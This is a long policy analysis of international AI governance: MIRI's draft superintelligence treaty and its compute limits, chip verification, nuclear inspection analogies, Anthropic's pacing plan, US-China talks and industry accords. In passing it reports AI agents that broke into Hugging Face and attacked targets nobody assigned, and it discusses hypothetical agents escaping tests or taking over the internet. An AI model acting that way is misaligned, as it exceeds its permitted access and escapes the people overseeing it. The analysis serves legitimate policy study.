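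This approach has the advantage of not needing anyone's agreement. A hospital with well-protected systems is safer from both criminals and escaped AI agents, even if the United States never signs a treaty. The Commission had already presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity on 7 July, as reported in Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). But better network security doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Defenders may also need early access to the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and that access again depends on the developers.

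### No sign of a negotiating mandate

By early December, Hungary's call for the EU to initiate an agreement had not led to any publicly reported request for a negotiating mandate. The first formal step is a Commission recommendation to open talks, and press accounts of the ministers' meeting mention neither a recommendation nor a joint request for one.

Tanács would need allies to change that. Under Article 241 TFEU, the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal if 14 of the 27 governments agree, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The governments would first have to decide what they wanted to negotiate, because a mandate for the inspectors Hungary proposes would differ greatly from one for incident reporting or for autonomous weapons, the subject Pakosta raised.

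EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen castle in eastern Belgium. They cannot open negotiations themselves, but the Commission would find it hard to ignore a request from all 27 of them.

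## Treaty proposals with limits and inspections

Under Hungary's proposal, experts could stop a model they judged too risky, but public accounts of the paper do not explain how they would measure the risk or what would happen if a company refused. Several research groups have drafted treaties that cover these points in detail, including the number of chips a company may keep without inspection. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

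### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most complete treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an annotated draft that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The draft itself defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

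Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

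If a developer exceeds these limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the figure at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers who exceed the EU figure take on duties, whereas MIRI's draft would make it illegal to exceed its limit. The drafters estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as much computation as the draft allows, and neither was the most capable model of its time. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but companies could do little to improve them.

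The second limit is on hardware. Anyone with a connected group of chips that has more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At half speed, which is more realistic, they need two weeks and four years. Someone cheating with a small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit quite easily, but would need years to exceed the upper one.

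These figures would soon be out of date if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need a twenty-seventh as much after three years, and less than one H100 could do what once took 16. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. To prevent this, the draft also bans research that makes frontier models more capable or undermines verification. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

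### Who decides, and what happens after a breach

The draft's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of a technical body, who could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both members agreed to keep it. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two members could invite other states to join the Council's discussions.

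The Council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a party suspects a violation. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's proactive decisions. Under that wording, China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft also relies on each power monitoring the other with its own satellites and intelligence services.

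The response to a breach starts with diplomacy and a dispute procedure, followed by sanctions. If these fail, Article XII recognises a right to targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). This is the draft's most controversial provision. A treaty alone could not make such attacks lawful, because the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the Charter overrides other treaties. A state that never joined would also not have consented to Article XII. Striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the threat is most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build a superintelligence.

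A state that withdrew would lose the right to use chips it already had, because only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to a superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It could also face the measures in Article XII. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a party leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. MIRI's stricter terms would discourage such withdrawals, but they may also make governments more reluctant to join.

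The whole draft depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later. They assume that leaders who understood the danger would want to act. That is possible, but such leaders could still doubt that their rival would keep its word.

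### Designs that start elsewhere

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in August 2023 by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a system based on market access. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety standards and was enforcing them on its developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting AI chips to those jurisdictions.

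The idea comes from fields such as civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well states supervise their airlines. The EU does something similar with personal data, which can flow more freely to countries whose protection the Commission has found adequate. This approach would need far fewer inspectors than MIRI's draft, because they would mostly examine regulators' work instead of watching chips. It would also leave each government to supervise its own developers, which might make it easier for the US or China to accept.

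Market access puts pressure on the two powers only if enough of their customers take part. The EU, Japan and Britain together could probably make certification valuable to American companies, while a group of small economies would mostly harm itself. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer could not tell whether the software in a washing machine, for example, was written with help from an uncertified model. Countries that lost trade could complain under world trade rules, and the others would have to argue that a security or public-safety exception applied. The design also leaves out military AI.

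Another group of researchers has designed an agreement for middle powers, countries with real influence but no prospect of leading the AI race. They argue that such countries can do little to make the United States or China manage the risk of extinction. Even if all went well, in their view, a middle power would depend on an overwhelmingly strong ally and have to hope that the ally respected its sovereignty. They want middle powers to form a coalition that deters anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. For verification, they suggest rules like those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft.

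Such a coalition would have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and much of the memory. But the United States could pressure members one at a time and offer some of them a reason to leave early. The coalition could impose heavy penalties on defectors, though governments would accept these only if they were already deeply worried about superintelligence. Several likely members also depend on American military protection, so they seem unlikely to cut off chip supplies to the United States.

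Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centres and recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States stay ahead of China. Because the United States needs their help, they could ask for something in return. This advice is more realistic about existing alliances, but it does nothing to slow the race. A government could use its position in the supply chain to ask for inspections instead of a share of the profits.

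### What inspectors could count

All the designs with limits need to detect a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their method has roughly five steps:

1. **Find the chips.** Governments combine sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. They also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies make them.
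2. **Bring the chips together.** Owners of more than the permitted number move them to facilities that inspectors can visit.
3. **Watch what the chips are doing.** Inspectors check whether a cluster is training a model or only running one that already exists.
4. **Check declared runs.** For training between the two thresholds, the developer must show how much computation it used and that it used only approved methods.
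5. **Check on the people.** Inspectors and intelligence services interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, to find out whether anyone is working on banned methods.

Large data centers are hard to hide. The processors in 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a site that size needs power lines and buildings visible from space. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Satellites would not find them, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records or informants.

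Existing chips are the hardest to register in the first step. A register of only new chips would be easier to start, since factories could enter each chip before shipping it. Scher and colleagues reject this as insufficient, because even a small share of the very large existing stock could train a dangerous model. They do not trust voluntary registration either, since each power would assume the other was hiding chips.

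The third step depends on technology that is not ready. Chips in a training run usually exchange large amounts of data with one another, while a model that answers customers can run on a few chips at a time. But developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and much of that work looks like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope chips will eventually have tamper-resistant mechanisms that report what the chips are doing, but they write that remote checks are at an early stage and that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher also acknowledged how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

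*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a fairly hopeful assessment. It describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. The same gap remains, however, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment. An earlier set of case studies, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), also listed verification methods and the response to violations as subjects for future research.

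The fifth step is the weakest, because an algorithm can fit on a few pages. An inspector can count chips without learning that somebody has found a way to use them ten times better. No one can count the copies of a model either, and inspectors have no reliable way to find weights on a stolen disk. For now, a treaty that required countries to declare large data centres would be far easier to verify than one that banned a line of research.

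### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In early September 2026, before Jonas Gahr Støre compared a future AI body with the International Atomic Energy Agency, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for a global authority on the same model. *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reports that he was responding to the incidents with AI agents and had in mind common safety standards, testing requirements and a duty to report serious incidents. In another interview, he said that only an agreement between the United States and China would solve the problem, according to TVN24's *Apel z Niemiec. "Nie możemy lekceważyć*. ACS's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has also called for a pact between the two countries, similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

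Under the nuclear non-proliferation system, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They keep accounts of all their nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it knows how large a gap in the accounts would matter.

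Hahn says in *Braucht KI eine internationale Aufsichtsbehörde?*, a report for the German broadcaster ZDF, that AI has no uranium and no plants to inspect. This is only half true, because data centres can be inspected and advanced chips are scarce enough to count. The more serious difference is that inspectors cannot tell from a chip what it will be used for. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can recommend films or train a frontier model. AI also has no equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. The closest equivalent is a compute threshold, which becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve.

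The nuclear agency deals with governments, but private companies build AI. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, told ZDF that an international AI authority would usually have no powers of its own to enforce directly against companies. The nuclear agency has no such powers over private electricity companies either. Those companies admit inspectors because their governments have agreed to inspections and passed the necessary laws. Hacker's point mainly means that states would have to legislate first, which the EU has already partly done.

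Christian Djeffal, a law professor in Munich, thinks the nuclear model applies only partly to AI because the danger comes from AI's secondary effects, for example on computer security, rather than from a single dangerous mechanism. He warned that an institution would have little real power if the United States and China saw no benefit in it. Both superpowers saw a benefit in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because they wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and the treaty let them keep their own. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT choose which of their civilian sites to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a frontier AI treaty, the countries leading in AI would need to accept inspections first, so the treaty would have more in common with arms control between rivals than with the IAEA's ordinary work.

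Wildberger's three proposals do not need nuclear-style inspections, though. Common standards and incident reports are closer to how countries cooperate on aviation safety. Both professors thought national safety institutes could start by sharing information on incidents, testing methods and countermeasures. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes much closer to a nuclear model. Anyone controlling large amounts of computing power would report its use to a national and an international agency, and later the hardware would report it automatically. The international agency would agree computing limits with its member states, which would make the limits legally binding. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

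### How Europe shares nuclear inspections

Europe already has a system in which regional and international inspectors share the work. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same member states and institutions as the EU but is legally separate, has inspected civilian nuclear material since before the NPT existed. The Commission employs its inspectors, who have access to any place, data or person needed to check that operators use material as declared. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months after it exported enriched uranium by mistake, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision.

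The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, raised the question of who would inspect Euratom's members. The members did not want IAEA inspectors to duplicate the work of Euratom's inspectors or learn commercial secrets. The Soviet Union and others objected to Europeans inspecting themselves. Article III allowed states to make agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". Euratom and its seven members without nuclear weapons signed such an agreement, known as INFCIRC/193, with the IAEA in April 1973.

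Under the agreement, operators give the Commission details of their plants and keep accounts of their material. The Commission checks the accounts and sends reports to the Agency. The Agency then verifies the Commission's findings, partly with its own measurements, and must take account of how effective the European system is. The two inspectorates plan their visits together, and a liaison committee deals with problems. If the Agency's board concludes that the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons, it can take the case to the UN.

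Euratom and the Agency took a long time to reach a sensible division of labour. Their agreement entered into force only in February 1977, and for years afterwards they disagreed about how much the Agency should do itself. In 1992 they adopted a "new partnership approach", in which one inspector would, where possible, do a job that had previously taken one from each side. By then inspectors in Iraq had discovered a secret weapons programme that routine checks of declared material had missed. The Agency responded by asking countries for wider access, including to undeclared places. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed a protocol on this in 1998, and it took effect in 2004.

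For AI, the AI Office could take the role that the Commission has in nuclear inspections. Developers would report once, to the Office, and an international body would verify the Office's findings with some tests of its own. The treaty could set confidentiality rules for the information the Office passes on. INFCIRC/193 also shows that a mixed agreement can work when the EU's institutions do most of the daily inspections, since Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons are all parties to it.

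An AI version would face the same objection to self-inspection. The Commission promotes European AI and helps to fund computing centres for it, so an American official might doubt its report on Mistral AI. Independent tests by the international body would answer much of that concern, as they did for nuclear material. The Commission's nuclear inspectors also have far stronger powers than the AI Office has over models, and they have reactors and fuel plants to inspect across the EU, while the AI Office would have few training sites to visit. INFCIRC/193 does not cover France, which has nuclear weapons and made its own, looser agreement. If the leading AI powers insisted on a similar exception, the shared inspections would work well in Europe but miss most frontier AI development.

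### Proposals to slow down

People inside the AI industry have suggested less drastic measures that could start before any treaty. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on agreements on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American. Under the 1987 treaty on such missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty was a good example of verification between rivals, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine and that he believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

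By September the idea was known as pacing, after an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a giant rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off. He thought nearly all the signatories wanted better chatbots and better medicine, but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator supported the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

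Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

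His first step is to give outside evaluators permanent access to each company, much like that of employees. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Anthropic committed itself to this alone, and its evaluators can publish findings unedited, although the company may black out passages for security, legal or commercial reasons. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

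Amodei would slow AI development only as far as the American lead over China allows. He wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. MIRI's draft offers China equal control over the treaty, whereas Amodei asks China to cooperate while accepting that it should stay behind, which gives it little reason to agree. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

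The second essay, of 30 November, deals mainly with American legislation. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also proposes a "speed limit" under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait.

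Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

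*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day version throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue during the delay.

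Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on assumptions, which nobody has been able to test, about how AI speeds up research. The comparison between the measures is more useful than the number of days, and it suggests that a rule on how companies use a new model internally gains more time than a delay before training it. Anthropic delayed its training run to improve security, so counting only the days gained leaves out part of the delay's purpose.

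Lifland supports embedded evaluators but disagrees mainly about timing. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume research only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Amodei must believe careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense.

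Mowshowitz is right that Amodei mostly asserts this belief, at least in the opening of the second essay. But Lifland's alternative also assumes that China would treat an American pause as a sign of good faith, which nobody can show in advance. Embedded evaluators are worth having under either view, because a later treaty would need people who already know how to check a laboratory's work.

### The price of strict limits

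An inspector who knows how a company arranges its chips may learn something about its methods, and a rival government could use inspections to look for weaknesses or steal a model. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could expose sensitive information and would give up the American lead. Monitoring devices could limit leaks if they reported only whether a cluster complied with the rules. Until such devices exist, governments would have to choose between less certainty and more intrusive visits.

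Limits would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei opposes a halt partly for this reason, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep today's models and could develop specialised ones. The limits might allow a small system for designing drugs, but they would rule out a new general model able to do scientific research. Scher and colleagues justify the delay mainly by the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, assuming that someone builds AI better than humans at every task. Anyone who thinks the chance is far smaller will think the delay unjustified.

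Polish deputy minister Dariusz Standerski prefers investing in cybersecurity, which suggests a cheaper alternative of building better defences and letting AI progress. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get the new capabilities before defenders have fixed every important system, and that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may remain easier to use than to stop. Their argument is stronger for pathogens than for software, since companies can send a software update to millions of machines in a day.

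A treaty could also concentrate power. Governments that track chips, question researchers and license training could use the same powers to silence critics. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards. But their proposed Executive Council would begin with only two states, and because it would decide by consensus, either could keep a third out. The EU could therefore join the treaty, host inspectors and lose access to new models without ever getting a vote on when the ban should end.

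## The United States, China, the G7 and the G20

A treaty with inspections would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither has accepted an international limit on its developers. European governments discuss AI safety with the US government mainly in the G7, in the G20 and alongside trade talks.

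### A dialogue and a hotline

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November and establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same promises in almost the same words.

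The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Beijing said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI".

The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards he ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he did not want to open American technology to a country that was at least a year behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks a pathway to global governance of AI, in which it wants the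 UN to play the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the talks, suggested more specific subjects, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are sensible places to start because neither government gains if a criminal group learns to make a pathogen. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

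The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue produces nothing. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power grid. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate, unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

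Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that line in 1963, but the agreement did not oblige either of them to use it. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The September texts are closer to the 1963 agreement, because they create a channel but no published duty to report anything through it.

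### What the Shenzhen meeting added

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures.

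Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The leaders' meeting may have been the exchange promised for November. Press accounts of it do not describe any session between technical experts.

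The main new result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would leave armies free to automate a great deal.

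According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that agreement in writing.

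Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is still technically "involved" in the decision. The understanding covers armies, so it does not affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a commercial model.

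Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). At the APEC summit, he had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he would accept a deal with China but not rules written by an international body. Neither government has published such a deal. The leaders' next chance to agree on one is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which Xi plans to attend.

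### The White House Accord

At home, Trump has preferred promises by companies to legislation. On 29 September he signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company promises four layers of control:

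1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

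The first layer is a direct response to the summer's break-ins. It covers training, where it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies. The accord also includes Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign the Paris Declaration.

The accord was easier for these companies to sign because they decide what counts as good enough. Under the third layer, an auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could find that every control works as designed even if the design is too weak to contain the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

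None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, publish an audit or report an incident to the government. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense" to codify these steps in law later.

### The American case against global rules

Trump objects that regulation could "destroy the tremendous potential" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He told Fox News that he could accept reasonable rules, but not ones that wiped out trillions of dollars of value. Bessent adds the security argument that Chinese models are dangerous because attackers use them, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

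Both arguments have some merit. Strict limits would delay useful products, and defenders do need capable models to find weaknesses in software. But the economic argument applies mainly to rules that stop or slow development, and sharing incident reports would be a very small burden by comparison. American developers have also had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and by Trump's own account they are still a year or more ahead of China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, which further weakens Bessent's argument.

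The American position could change, though probably not soon. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Republicans had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, but Yun Sun, director of the Stimson Center's China programme, told VOA that White House decisions would remain influential whatever Congress did.

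Some in the industry want the United States to lead the setting of international standards. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led body to set standards for testing models, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The US administration, which rejects "globalist" rules, might accept such a body. European governments would then have to decide whether to rely on tests they had not designed.

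### China's organisation in Shanghai

Unlike the United States, China says it wants global institutions for AI, and in 2025 it proposed one, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. That November, Xi told the APEC summit in South Korea that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

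China launched the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, at the time of its annual AI conference. Antena 3, citing Politico, reports that more than two dozen countries met and accepted China's lead in developing AI. Asia Times (2026) counts Chinese AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

Xi mostly offers these countries access to AI. In Shanghai he promoted open-source models, promised to help developing countries build their abilities and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi he proposed a shared cloud platform and an open-source community for the group's emerging economies. Governments that cannot afford American models have good reason to be interested. The Finnish and Norwegian call, by contrast, offers them only help with evaluation.

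Open models are also harder to control. Xi's public proposals do not include capability thresholds or inspections of Chinese laboratories. China has an interest in writing the rules through an organisation it leads, as American companies have an interest in standards written in Washington.

An EU member state could not simply join and help write those rules. If the rules dealt with subjects the AI Act already covers, the state would face the same objection Greece faced in the shipping case. It could take part in projects on training or research with less legal risk.

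### The G7's code and its questionnaire

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began, G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima process's voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

The G7 code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, including testing systems before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. It sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and each jurisdiction can apply the actions in its own way. This was convenient for the EU because the AI Act was still under negotiation and the code could not conflict with it.

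In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework so that the public could see what companies were doing under the code. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies better known for telecommunications or electronics than for frontier models. Meta and xAI did not report. Twenty is a respectable number for a voluntary exercise, but it is a poor measure of how well the code covers the greatest risks, because it counts companies that mainly use AI alongside frontier laboratories.

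The quality of the reports is harder to judge. Companies describe their own practices in free text, and nobody inspects their laboratories to check the descriptions. One company may explain in detail how it tests for biological risks while another writes only a paragraph about its principles, yet both count as having reported. One advantage over the reports the AI Office receives under the Code of Practice is that these are public, so a researcher can compare this year's answers with last year's and ask why a promise has disappeared.

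The Évian summit in June 2026 gave France a chance to expand G7 cooperation on AI safety, but the United States declined to join the group on testing and incidents that France proposed afterwards. The G7 works by consensus and cannot bind a member that refuses. France also has little time left, because its presidency ends in December. The United States takes over in 2027 and will set the G7's agenda.

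### Britain's year in the G20

Britain chairs the larger G20 in the same year. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of that presidency by advancing international standards and encouraging the use of AI on major global problems. His principles of 30 November, which include prompt incident reports and independent checks, are the closest thing so far to a draft agenda.

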